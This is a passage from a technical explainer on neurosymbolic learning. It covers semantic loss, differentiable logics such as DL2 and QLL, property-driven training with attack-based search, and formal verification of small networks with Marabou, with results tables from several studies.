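A shortcut that needs less computation treats each part of the rule as independent of the others and multiplies their separate counts, but the error can be arbitrarily large. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* instead uses tensor trains, which are chains of small matrices that a program multiplies together and compresses whenever they grow too large. The estimated counts were orders of magnitude more accurate, but this did not always improve learning. On picture Sudoku, the shortcut did about as well, with close to 99% of digits correct. The tensor trains had a clear advantage in arithmetic, where the carry from one column has to match the carry into the next. Some heavily compressed Sudoku circuits could not reliably tell valid boards from invalid ones, even though their count of valid boards was nearly right.

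Compilation can also introduce software errors. *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits* (2026), which deals with formal vocabularies of classes and relations, includes a proof in the proof checker Lean that one compilation step leaves the weighted model count unchanged. This proof makes the loss more trustworthy, but it does not show that the trained network obeys the rule.

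Language models need a different approximation because they generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the earlier ones, so the model doesn't provide a fixed list of independent probabilities to put into a circuit. The pseudo-semantic loss instead samples a text from the model and uses the probability of each possible token given the rest of that sample. These probabilities can be multiplied, so they can be put into a circuit, but the result describes only texts close to the sample.

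### What the original experiments found

Xu and colleagues first used the exactly-one rule to learn from images without labels. They kept the labels of 100 MNIST training images and removed the rest. For the unlabelled images, the only training signal was that each belongs to exactly one class. Over ten runs, average test accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38%. With 100 labels on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, it rose from 69.45% to 86.74%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, accuracy rose from 77.13% to 81.79% in a single run.

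The rule helps because it pushes the network to make confident predictions. Images of the same class tend to lie close together, so if a network is confident about every image, its decision boundaries usually fall in the gaps between classes. The logical formula itself may contribute little, though. A standard penalty on uncertain predictions, which uses no formula, reached 96.27% on the same MNIST task, about nine-tenths of the improvement. With all the labels available, the semantic loss made no real difference (99.36% against 99.34%).

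Rules about structured outputs are a better test, because a general preference for confidence can't express them. In the grid task described earlier, about 70% of outputs were valid paths after training with the semantic loss, but only 28.51% were exactly the right path, up from 5.62%. About 41% were therefore valid but wrong.

The third experiment used sushi rankings from 5,000 people. A network was given each person's ranking of six kinds of sushi and predicted their ranking of four others. It had 16 outputs, one for each pairing of a sushi with a position. With ordinary training, it produced a valid ranking for 2.72% of people and the correct ranking for 1.01%, a lower share than picking one of the 24 possible rankings at random would get right. Adding the semantic loss raised these figures to 55.28% and 13.59%, while accuracy on individual outputs fell from 75.78% to 72.43%. Both networks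 were small and deliberately simple, so the experiments show the effect of the loss, not the best achievable performance.

### How low does the loss have to be?

None of these networks always satisfied its rule, and a low loss would not have guaranteed that they did. For example, if the rule is "at least one of five" and every probability is 0.4, the chance that all five are false is 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the count is 0.922 and the loss is only 0.081. A program that needs a definite answer usually rounds each output at 0.5, which here makes all five false and violates the rule. The earlier example had a much higher loss, 0.541, but rounding its probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives a valid answer.

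The discrepancy arises because the loss describes random draws, while the program uses the single most probable assignment. A sufficiently low loss does settle the matter. With n independent outputs, rounding picks the likelier value of each one, which has a probability of at least 1/2. The rounded assignment therefore has a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ. If it broke the rule, the permitted assignments could have a total probability of at most 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, and the loss would be at least −ln(1 − 2⁻ⁿ). So whenever

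L(α, p) < −ln(1 − 2⁻ⁿ),

the most probable assignment satisfies the rule.

For five outputs the threshold is 0.0317. No higher threshold works for every rule, because if all five probabilities in the example are just under 0.5, rounding still breaks the rule and the loss is barely above 0.0317. The threshold falls to about 0.001 for ten outputs and 0.00000006 for the grid's 24 edges. A count stored as an ordinary 32-bit number would have to equal exactly 1 to meet the grid's threshold.

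The result also holds only for the input on which the loss was computed. Training reports usually give an average, which can hide a few large values. An average over 1,000 training inputs guarantees that every one of them passes the five-output threshold only if it is below 0.0000317. Even then, it guarantees nothing about inputs outside that set. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, likewise write that penalties in general encourage compliance but do not guarantee it on future inputs. If the aim is only to catch a bad output, it's easier to round the outputs and test the formula directly each time the network runs. Some networks go further and have a final layer that cannot produce an invalid output.

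### Making the network choose

Rounding goes wrong most easily when a network is undecided between several valid answers. If A, B and C each have probability 1/3, rounding turns all of them off, because "all off" has a probability of 0.30 and each of the three valid answers only 0.15. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, add a second penalty for this indecision, called neuro-symbolic entropy:

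H = −Σ P(y | α) ln P(y | α),

where the sum runs over the valid assignments y, and P(y | α) is the probability of y given that the rule holds. H is zero when one valid assignment has all of this probability. Ordinary entropy includes the invalid assignments too, so minimising it can make a network confident in an answer that breaks the rule. A further pass through the same circuit computes H.

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the grid and sushi tasks and added a harder one, in which a network finds the cheapest route across a 12-by-12 terrain map from the game Warcraft II. All figures are percentages of test outputs:

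| Task | Training | Rule satisfied | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | ordinary | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| | semantic loss | 69.9 | 28.5 |
| | with entropy | 91.6 | 30.1 |
| Sushi ranking | ordinary | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| | semantic loss | 69.8 | 15.0 |
| | with entropy | 96.0 | 18.2 |
| Warcraft route | ordinary | 56.9 | 44.8 |
| | semantic loss | 67.4 | 50.9 |
| | with entropy | 69.8 | 55.0 |

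The sushi figures for semantic loss are higher than those in the original experiment, which suggests that the size of the effect depends on training details. On the grid, the entropy term raised the share of valid paths by almost 22 percentage points but the share of correct paths by less than two, so most of the additional valid paths were wrong.

A network can also satisfy a rule in a way that defeats the rule's purpose. Ahmed and colleagues trained a generator of Super Mario levels with rules such as "below the top-left tile of a pipe there must be a left body tile". When they gave the semantic loss a large weight, the generator stopped drawing pipes, which satisfies every such rule. They fixed this by training the generator on ordinary levels first and then gradually increasing the weight. The share of valid levels almost doubled, and about 82% of the pipe tiles remained.

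### Does it matter that the outputs are independent?

The most sustained criticism of semantic loss concerns the independent draws in its definition. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps must not both be on. If the network gives the lamps separate probabilities r and g, the count is 1 − rg, and the loss is zero only if r = 0 or g = 0. Suppose a truck hides the light and the right belief is "red or green, equally likely, but never both". The network can't express this belief, because r = g = 0.5 also gives a probability of 0.25 to both lamps being on, which makes the loss 0.288. To bring the loss to zero, the network has to become certain that one particular lamp is off, without any evidence.

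For any rule, a network with zero loss is provably certain about enough outputs to make the rule true whatever the others are. The zero-loss solutions are also usually disconnected. If two digits must add up to 3, for example, the network has zero loss when it is certain of 1 + 2 or certain of 0 + 3. Halfway between these solutions, with each digit split evenly between its two values, the probability that the digits add up to 3 is only 0.5, so the loss is higher. Gradient descent can therefore get stuck at whichever solution it reaches first.

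Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the problem comes from leaving out negative examples, which here are pairs that break the rule. They represented each lamp by a handwritten 0 or 1 and told the network only whether each pair obeyed the rule. For negative pairs, they used the loss −ln(1 − count). The two independent classifiers learned to recognise the digits almost perfectly. When trained without the negative pairs, the classifiers reported both lamps off for every input, including those with both on. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires add that the criticism does not cover semi-supervised learning, where the semantic loss is only one term beside an ordinary loss on labels.

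This reply is convincing when negative examples or labels exist. But many rules, such as "exactly one class" or "the edges form a path", hold for every correct output, so the data contain no negative examples. The reply also doesn't address cases where positive and negative examples together do not determine the answer.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, tested such a case. A network saw two images, each a 0 or a 1, and learned only whether the digits differed. Swapping the names of the two digits leaves every answer unchanged, so the data cannot reveal which name is right. All 20 training runs learned to answer the question, but 11 of them read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, with high confidence. An independent model can't be suitably unsure here. If it gives each digit a probability of 0.5, it gives the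 same 0.5 to "same" and "different" and no longer answers the question.

A network with one output for each of the four possible pairs did learn to divide its probability equally between (0, 1) and (1, 0). It also needed a loss that favours an even spread over the valid pairs, because flexible models also tend to settle on one answer under the usual loss. Marra and colleagues describe independence as a modelling choice, and list systems that let symbols depend on each other directly. How much the choice matters depends on the use. A program that needs one definite path benefits from certainty, so Ahmed and colleagues add a penalty to increase it, but a car with a blocked view needs to represent its uncertainty.

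### Satisfying the rule through the wrong concepts

The swapped digits are an example of a reasoning shortcut, where a network gets the right final answers from wrong intermediate concepts. Formally, let β be the rule that turns concepts c into an answer. A shortcut is any relabelling a of the concepts, other than leaving them all unchanged, for which

β(a(c)) = β(c)

for every combination c that occurs in the data. The training loss is the same for the relabelled concepts as for the true ones, so more data of the same kind will not help.

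Marra and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a network reads three images of digits, and the only training signal is that the first two digits must add up to the third. Reading every image as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. They also recount a driving example in which a car must stop for red lights and for pedestrians, so a network can represent pedestrians as red lights and still make every decision correctly. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

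Shortcuts are less of a concern in the grid and sushi experiments, where the data include the correct value of every output. They become likely when the rule replaces labels, and replacing labels is one of the main reasons to use a semantic loss. According to van Krieken and colleagues, the most reliable remedy is to label the concepts themselves for at least some of the data, but this is expensive. A cheaper option is to train several networks and treat their disagreement about a concept as a sign that the data do not determine it.

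A formal proof would not reveal a shortcut either, because the formula refers to the symbols "0" and "1", and a network that swaps them satisfies it just as well as one that assigns them correctly. To detect the swap, someone has to compare the symbols with the images.

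## Can training on a logical formula make a network pass formal verification?

Training on a formula can greatly increase the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that the formula holds, though so far only on small networks. Results also vary widely between training runs. In the best case that Flinkow and colleagues reported in 2026, the share rose from zero to 99%. On a harder formula, it rose from zero to 46%, while five of the six competing methods stayed at zero and the other reached 10%.

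These methods use differentiable logics, which translate "and", "or", "not" and comparisons into functions of real numbers. Semantic loss needs outputs that behave like independent probabilities, whereas a differentiable logic can also constrain raw scores, speeds or angles. The logic translates each symbol separately, so the choice of function for each one matters a great deal.

### The training loop

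Property-driven training works as follows:

1. An engineer writes a rule of the form "for every input x in this region, φ holds for f(x)".
2. A differentiable logic translates φ into a logical loss, which falls as the outputs come closer to obeying φ.
3. For each training example, a PGD attack searches the surrounding region for the point where the logical loss is highest.
4. Gradient descent changes the weights to lower the prediction loss on the original example plus λ times the logical loss at the point the attack found.
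5. After training, a verifier checks the original formula. If it finds a counterexample, the engineer can train again, shrink the region or revise the rule.

The weight λ must be set carefully because different logics produce losses of very different sizes. Flinkow and colleagues recompute it during training so that the logical loss's gradient, once multiplied by λ, is half as long as the prediction loss's gradient.

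Steps 2 and 5 require two translations of the same rule, one for the training program and one for the verifier. Vehicle is a specification language meant to keep them consistent. The engineer writes the rule once, and a compiler turns it into a loss function for PyTorch or TensorFlow, queries for the verifier Marabou, and code for a proof assistant such as Agda. Vehicle's tutorial *Property-Driven Training* shows why retraining is necessary. Marabou proved a small Fashion-MNIST network robust around 82.6% of 500 images at the smallest radius tested. At three larger radii, the figure fell to 29.8%, 3.8% and 0%.

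The same tutorial shows how easily a hand translation goes wrong. Its first example turns the rule f(0) > 2 into a loss, with negative numbers meaning "true". The loss should be 2 − f(0), but the tutorial gives f(0) − 2, and minimising that would push the output below 2. A compiler that generates both translations removes one source of such mistakes. The experiments below did not test this advantage, because the researchers wrote their training losses in a separate PyTorch framework and used Vehicle only to run the verifier.

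### Turning "and" and "or" into arithmetic

Differentiable logics fall into several families. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), from 2019, measures violation on a scale that starts at zero. Fuzzy logics are much older and give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so training minimises 1 minus that degree. A third family comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about how signals change over time. The newest, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), uses the whole number line, with negative values for "true" and positive values for "false".

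In the table, a and b are the numbers already computed for the two parts of a formula.

| Logic | Scale | a and b | a or b | What "and" gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 is true, larger is worse | a + b | a · b | idempotence |
| Gödel | 0 false to 1 true | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | response to both parts |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 false to 1 true | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | idempotence, response to both parts |
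| Product | 0 false to 1 true | ab | a + b − ab | idempotence |
| Yager (r > 1) | 0 false to 1 true | max(1 − ((1 − a)ʳ + (1 − b)ʳ)^(1/r), 0) | min((aʳ + bʳ)^(1/r), 1) | idempotence, response to both parts |
| STL metric, as a loss | negative true, positive false | exponentially weighted average, leaning towards the worse part | the same, leaning towards the better part | associativity |
| QLL | negative true, positive false | (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)) | −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)) | idempotence |

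The number p in QLL sets its hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum of the two losses and "or" approaches the minimum, which are their ordinary logical meanings on this scale. At small p, both smoothly blend the two losses. The STL metric has a similar setting.

Differentiable logics also differ in how they translate comparisons. DL2 translates "a ≤ b" as max(a − b, 0), which is zero whenever the comparison holds. QLL and the STL metric use a − b, which keeps falling as the comparison holds by a wider margin.

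### Why no connective has every useful property

The last column of the table lists three desirable properties of "and". It should be idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as A. It should be associative, so that the grouping of a long conjunction doesn't matter. Improving either part should also improve the whole, a property researchers call shadow-lifting. Gödel's minimum lacks this last property. It scores a conjunction of 0.1 and 0.2 as 0.1, and does the same for 0.1 and 0.9, so improving the second part during training doesn't raise the score.

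In 2020, Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on the real numbers has all three properties. A short argument shows why. If "and" is idempotent and associative, then

a ∧ (a ∧ b) = (a ∧ a) ∧ b = a ∧ b.

The expressions at the two ends have the same first operand, a, and the same value. If the value always rises with the second operand, their second operands must be equal too, so a ∧ b = b. The mirror-image argument gives a ∧ b = a. These two equations can't both be true when a and b differ.

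The theorem needs all three conditions. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, state it without idempotence. That version is false, because ordinary addition is associative and responds to both operands. Errors like this are one reason to check the mathematics by computer. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, formalised the main logics in the proof assistant Rocq and report finding and correcting errors in the literature.

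Every designer therefore has to choose which property to give up. The STL metric is not associative, so the value of a conjunction can depend on how its terms are grouped. DL2 is not idempotent, and its error has no limit because writing a condition twice doubles its penalty. QLL is not idempotent either, but "A and A" exceeds A by exactly (ln 2)/p, which is 0.69 at p = 1 and 0.14 at p = 5.

### A worked example

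Take the rule "5 ≤ f(x) and f(x) ≤ 10". DL2 turns it into

max(5 − f, 0) + max(f − 10, 0),

and QLL with p = 1 turns it into

ln(e^(5 − f) + e^(f − 10)).

The gradients in the table show how fast each loss changes with f.

| f(x) | Rule holds? | DL2 loss | DL2 gradient | QLL loss | QLL gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | no | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | yes | 0 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.91 |
| 7.5 | yes | 0 | 0 | −1.81 | 0 |

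The DL2 and QLL losses are almost identical when the rule fails. At f = 9, where the rule holds, DL2 is flat, but QLL still has a gradient that pushes the output towards 7.5, the middle of the permitted range.

This difference affects the attack even more than the weight update. Suppose f is 9 at the attack's starting point, but 11 at some other point in the region. With QLL, PGD follows the gradient towards higher outputs and so towards the violation. With DL2, the gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow and may report no violation without really searching the region. The fuzzy logics also have zero gradient once a comparison holds.

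QLL's smoothness introduces errors of its own, because its "and" is always slightly higher than the true maximum. At f = 10, for example, the loss is +0.007 even though the rule holds. This error is on the safe side, since a negative value for a conjunction of comparisons guarantees that every comparison holds at that input.

Its "or" errs in the other direction. Suppose a rule requires at least one of two comparisons to hold, and both fail by 0.3. With p = 1, the loss is

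−ln(e^(−0.3) + e^(−0.3)) = 0.3 − ln 2 = −0.39,

which reads as satisfied. Two near misses have added up to an apparent success. Raising p to 5 gives +0.16, which has the right sign, but two violations of 0.1 would still come out negative. In general, an "or" of n parts can hide violations of up to (ln n)/p. Anyone who wants to know whether the rule holds at a particular input can avoid the problem by evaluating the original formula there. Training can't do so as easily, because it needs the smooth version for its gradients.

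### Which kind of robustness?

Most experiments with these logics train for some version of robustness, and the versions differ more than you would expect from their names. In 2022, Casadio and colleagues described the main versions, each of which applies to every input x′ within ε of a data point x with true class y.

| Name | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | class y has the highest score at x′ |
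| Strong classification robustness | the score of class y at x′ is at least δ |
| Standard robustness | no score changes by more than δ between x and x′ |
| Lipschitz robustness | the change in output is at most L times the distance from x to x′ |

Lipschitz robustness is the strongest form of stability here and implies standard robustness with δ = Lε if both use the same measure of distance. Neither requires the network's predictions to be correct. Standard robustness doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same, because a small change in the scores can reverse the order of two that are nearly equal.

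Strong classification robustness is often a weak guarantee in practice. It ensures that the network picks the true class if the outputs are probabilities and the threshold δ is above 0.5, as in the original DL2 experiments, which used 0.52. But Marabou could not handle the function that turns scores into probabilities, so later researchers applied the rule to raw scores. A network can then satisfy a threshold of 3 by giving the true class a score of 3.1, even if a wrong class scores 5.

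A network that does well on one definition of robustness may do badly on another. Casadio and colleagues pointed out that ordinary adversarial training optimises for one particular definition, regardless of which property the engineer later tries to verify. Property-driven training avoids this mismatch by using the same formula for training and verification, provided that the verifier supports it. In their 2024 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues trained for standard robustness but could not verify it, because that property compares two runs of the network and their verification tools accepted only one.

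### What the verifier found in 2026

The most informative experiments so far are those Flinkow and colleagues published in May 2026. They trained small networks, with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the photographs of dice described earlier. They used the same training settings for every logic and averaged each result over five random seeds. The baseline was ordinary training without any attack or logical loss.

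After training, they attacked each network on the test set, using the loss from the logic it was trained with. They then ran Marabou on a fixed random subset of the test inputs, with a limit of 30 seconds per input. Training took almost four days of computing time and verification almost nine.

The table gives percentages. "Survived attack" is the share of inputs on which the attack found no violation, and "undecided" is the share on which Marabou returned no result in time. Marabou found a counterexample for the remaining inputs. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five runs. STL and QLL use a hardness setting of 5.

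| Rule | Training | Accuracy | Survived attack | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.2 | ordinary | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 |
| | Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| | STL | 97.7 | 68.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| | QLL | 96.1 | 67.7 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 |
| Clothing/footwear, Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | ordinary | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
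| | DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 |
| | QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| Strong classification robustness, MNIST, ε = 0.1 | ordinary | 97.6 | 19.3 | 2.0 ± 1.9 | 14.2 |
| | DL2 | 97.6 | 100.0 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 29.2 |
| | STL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 |
| | QLL | 97.5 | 100.0 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 6.6 |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces, dice, ε = 4/255 | ordinary | 83.8 | 25.6 | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 |
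| | DL2 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 |
| | Gödel | 83.4 | 85.8 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 10.3 |
| | STL | 82.9 | 41.8 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 4.4 |
| | QLL | 82.5 | 51.5 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 |

The clothing/footwear rule says that if an image shows an item of clothing, the network must score its true class above every footwear class, and if it shows footwear, above every clothing class. The rule allows a network to confuse a shirt with a coat but not with a sandal. Ordinary networks satisfy it on around 19% of images. QLL raises this figure to 87.2% but lowers accuracy by about two percentage points. Using p = 1 instead of 5 raises it to 97.4% and lowers accuracy by another point.

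Some of the other comparisons are less certain because results varied widely between runs. DL2's average of 10.4% on MNIST has a standard deviation of 21.6 points, which is roughly what one good run and four near zero would produce. QLL's results, which average 46.0%, also varied widely. Part of this variation comes from the time limit, since the undecided share varied just as much. At half the radius, ε = 0.1, Marabou proved the MNIST rule for 88.2% of inputs after QLL training, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and for 38.6% after DL2 training.

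Flinkow and colleagues' results are less one-sided than their claim that QLL beats every other logic on every rule. QLL ties with STL on strong classification robustness, both on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, where the two logics raise the verified share from zero to 99.0%. On an easier dice rule, "never predict two opposite faces", QLL reaches 82.9% and STL 82.4%, each at its best setting. On the harder dice rule, QLL beats ordinary training by 8.5 points, but this is less than one standard deviation, and the test set contained only 68 photographs.

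### Which part of QLL makes the difference?

STL and QLL tie on strong classification robustness because the rule is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or" to translate, so both produce exactly the same loss. DL2's loss differs only in replacing negative values with zero. Removing this cut-off raised the verified share from 24.2% to 93.4%, which suggests that it matters a great deal whether the loss keeps providing a training signal after the rule holds.

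The connectives matter as well, since STL also has no cut-off, yet training with it produced no verified classification robustness on MNIST. Flinkow and colleagues point out that the gradient of STL's "and" can point in a rather different direction from the true maximum's. They also treat the fuzzy logics' weak results as evidence that shadow-lifting helps. That is harder to accept, because product logic has shadow-lifting too and did no better than the other fuzzy logics. All the fuzzy logics also have a flat region, which could explain their weak results instead.

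On classification robustness there is a simpler explanation for QLL's success. The rule says that no class i may outscore the true class c, and QLL translates it as

(1/p) ln Σ e^(p(yᵢ − y_c)),

where the sum runs over all ten classes. At p = 1, this is exactly the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. Minimising it at the worst point an attack can find is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. With p = 5, the scores are multiplied by 5 first and the result is divided by 5, but the formula is otherwise the same. The experiment had no adversarially trained network for comparison, so it can't show whether the logic adds anything to the older method on this rule. The clothing/footwear and dice results are better evidence for QLL, because there is no standard loss for those rules.

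### Why attack scores mislead

On MNIST, the verifier proved the rule for none of the inputs when the network was trained with Gödel logic. It left only 0.4% undecided, so more than 99% had a real counterexample. The attack missed almost all of these, and 94.7% of inputs survived it, which makes Gödel logic appear to be the best method if judged by the attack alone.

Flinkow and colleagues repeated the attack on the same networks, using QLL's loss to guide it. Gödel's score fell from 94.7% to 0.3% and DL2's from 70.4% to 23.1%, while QLL's stayed at about 68%. On clothing/footwear, DL2's score fell from 99.8% to 61.8%, while QLL's remained at 99.0%. The networks hadn't changed, so the scores that fell had been too high because the original attacks had lost their gradient.

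The same failure must have affected training, because the training attack uses the same loss. If the attack finds no violation, the logical penalty is zero and the network learns only from the data. On the easier dice rule, the verified shares, undecided shares and standard deviations for Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic match those of ordinary training to the last digit, so the logical loss seems to have had no effect in those runs.

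The gap between the attack and verification results comes partly from verifier timeouts, not only from violations the attack missed. For DL2 on the clothing/footwear rule, 99.8% of inputs survived the attack. Marabou proved the rule for 31.0% of inputs, ran out of time on 36.6%, and found that the rule fails around the remaining 32.4%. With no time limit, the verified share could have been anywhere from 31.0% to 67.6%. For QLL on the same rule, the range is 87.2% to 99.2%.

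A better loss doesn't make the attack reliable either. After QLL training on the harder dice rule, an attack guided by QLL's own loss found no counterexample for about half the inputs, but only 20.6% were verified or undecided. Even the best attack in the study therefore missed counterexamples for more than a quarter of the test photographs.

Random testing is weaker still. The ordinary MNIST network satisfied the classification rule at 94.0% of random points within ε = 0.2 of the test images, but Marabou found a violation in every neighbourhood it examined. In 784 dimensions, violations can occupy a tiny fraction of the volume and still be easy for an attacker to find.

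### Earlier evidence from images and a drone

The 2024 comparison had already found the same gap with fewer logics. Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST networks to keep the true class's raw score at 3 or more within ε = 0.4. Networks trained with DL2 and with a fuzzy logic both had perfect attack scores. Marabou then checked 500 test images at several radii, again with a limit of 30 seconds. The percentages leave out images on which it ran out of time:

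| Radius | Ordinary | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.87 | 99.80 | 99.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 92.98 | 92.70 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 55.29 | 52.16 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 33.91 | 27.18 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20.51 | 9.22 |

The last row looks better than it should because it leaves out the timeouts. DL2's 20.51% is 73 of the 356 images that Marabou decided, which is 14.6% of all 500. For fuzzy logic, the share of all 500 is 5.4%. In both cases, Marabou found counterexamples for more than half of the 500 images, despite the perfect attack scores.

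The table suggests that it is practical to train on a larger region than the one that needs a proof. These networks were trained at a radius of 0.4 and were almost always verifiable at 0.1, a large improvement over ordinary training, while accuracy fell by less than four points.

In image tasks the region is usually a small cube around each picture, but a control system's inputs have physical meanings, so an engineer can set separate limits for each one. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, modified the PGD attack to search boxes of any shape. They tested it on a simulated gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A small network reads six quantities, including speed, pitch and position, and moves the drone's centre of mass to keep it on a straight downward path.

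One rule requires the output to pitch the drone down when it is far above the path. The network satisfied this rule under attack in 34.38% of test cases before training on it and 98.44% afterwards. For a rule that keeps the output in a middle range when the drone is close to the path, DL2 raised this share from zero to 95.31%. For Lipschitz robustness, fuzzy logic raised it from zero to 93.75%, and DL2 raised it to 71.88%.

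However, training with the Lipschitz rule made control less accurate. The network's output ranges only from 0.181 to 0.193, and its typical error after ordinary training was 0.00036, or 3% of that range. With the Lipschitz rule, the error rose to 0.0018 using DL2 and 0.0022 using fuzzy logic, or 15% and 18% of the range.

Flinkow and colleagues did not run a verifier on the drone controller, so these scores have the same weakness as Gödel's 94.7%. They used a stronger attack, with 50 steps and 80 restarts, but it still followed the loss of the logic under test. All the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each one comes from only 64 test cases.

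The boxes only approximate the original condition for "far above the path", which relates the drone's height to its horizontal position, because a box can only give each input fixed limits. The researchers therefore used the horizontal position from a data point to set the limit on height. The network trained on a set of similar rules, and proving those would not automatically prove the original.

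### Obeying a rule by avoiding it

A network can also satisfy "if A then B" by keeping A false. The 2024 comparison included a rule of this kind for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. For example, if the network gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.1, it must give "dog" at least as high a probability as "frog". With Łukasiewicz logic, the rules held under attack for 97.07% of test images, but classification accuracy fell from 62.83% to 18.66%. The network had learned to give the true class a low probability, so the condition seldom applied.

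Reichenbach's version of "if a then b" encourages this. Its truth value is 1 − a + ab. The derivative with respect to a is b − 1, which is negative whenever b is less than fully true, so gradient descent lowers a. This matches modus tollens, the valid inference that if b is false, a must be false too. The researchers had listed this as an advantage of Reichenbach's formula, but in training it reduced accuracy to 13.06%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. DL2 avoided the problem on this rule. It raised accuracy slightly, to 65.54%, and its attack score rose from 36.96% to 61.69%.

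Formal verification does not protect against this, because a rule whose condition never applies counts as true. A mistake in the condition can make a rule true in the same way. In the drone study, the printed definition of "moving fast" requires a forward speed of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed forward speeds range from 0.97 to 3.49. This is probably a misprint for the vertical speed, whose range does include −0.3. A verifier given the printed version would immediately prove the rule for any network. It is therefore worth checking how often a rule's condition holds on real data, alongside accuracy and the verified share.

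### What the theorems prove

Two theorems connect these losses with logical truth. The older one, from DL2, is that the loss is exactly zero if and only if the formula is satisfied. Capucci and colleagues object that training never quite reaches zero. That is fair for the average loss over a training set, but DL2 routinely reaches zero at individual inputs, as it does at f = 9 in the worked example.

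A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only the inputs at which the loss was computed. In the 2026 experiment on strong classification robustness, 100.0% of test inputs survived attack after DL2 training, so DL2's loss was zero, to the precision reported, at the points the attack returned. But Marabou proved the rule for only 24.2% of the inputs it checked.

Capucci and colleagues wanted a theorem that gives a meaning to every value of the loss. They built QLL as a proof system in which each proof has a numerical strength. The network's outputs set the strengths of the starting assumptions, and each step of a proof combines the strengths of the steps before it, by multiplication or by a smooth form of addition. The provability of a formula is the greatest strength that its proofs can reach. Their adequacy theorem states that, for a fixed network and a fixed input,

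provability = e^(−loss).

In the worked example, the output 12 has a loss of 2 and a provability of 0.14, while the output 9 has a loss of −0.95 and a provability of 2.6. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising provability. This gives a principled reason to minimise a QLL loss. Earlier logics provided no such reason for values other than zero.

The theorem does not turn a low loss into a yes/no guarantee. Capucci and colleagues derive a yes/no version in which a formula counts as satisfied if its provability is above zero. But provability is e^(−loss), which is above zero for every finite loss, so the output 12 passes this test even though it breaks the rule. A stricter test would require a provability of at least 1, which means a loss of at most zero. Flinkow and colleagues prove that this test agrees with ordinary truth in the limit where p is infinite. At finite p, it can accept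 a violation. The two violations of 0.3 that QLL's "or" combined into a loss of −0.39 have a provability of 1.5, so they pass.

To check a network on a single input, an engineer can evaluate the formula directly and needs neither theorem. The difficult part of a specification is the requirement that it hold for every input in a region. Capucci and colleagues state that their theory does not yet cover this requirement when the region is continuous, and they handle it outside the logic, with the PGD search. They plan to add quantifiers based on integrals. An integral gives little weight to a violation that occupies little volume, so at finite hardness a network might score well even though a counterexample exists.

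Flinkow and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no bound linking the measured loss to satisfaction of the rule. A proof needs an upper bound on the loss over the whole region. Bound propagation can compute one, but an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

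## How does training on proved bounds produce certifiably robust networks?

Certified training lowers a proved bound on the loss, so gradient descent favours weights for which the proved bounds are close to the network's real outputs. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, where each pixel may change by up to 2/255. Certified accuracy was 1.2% after adversarial training and 64.4% after certified training, but accuracy on unaltered images was lower after certified training, at 81.6% compared with 88.2%.

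### Bounding the worst case from both sides

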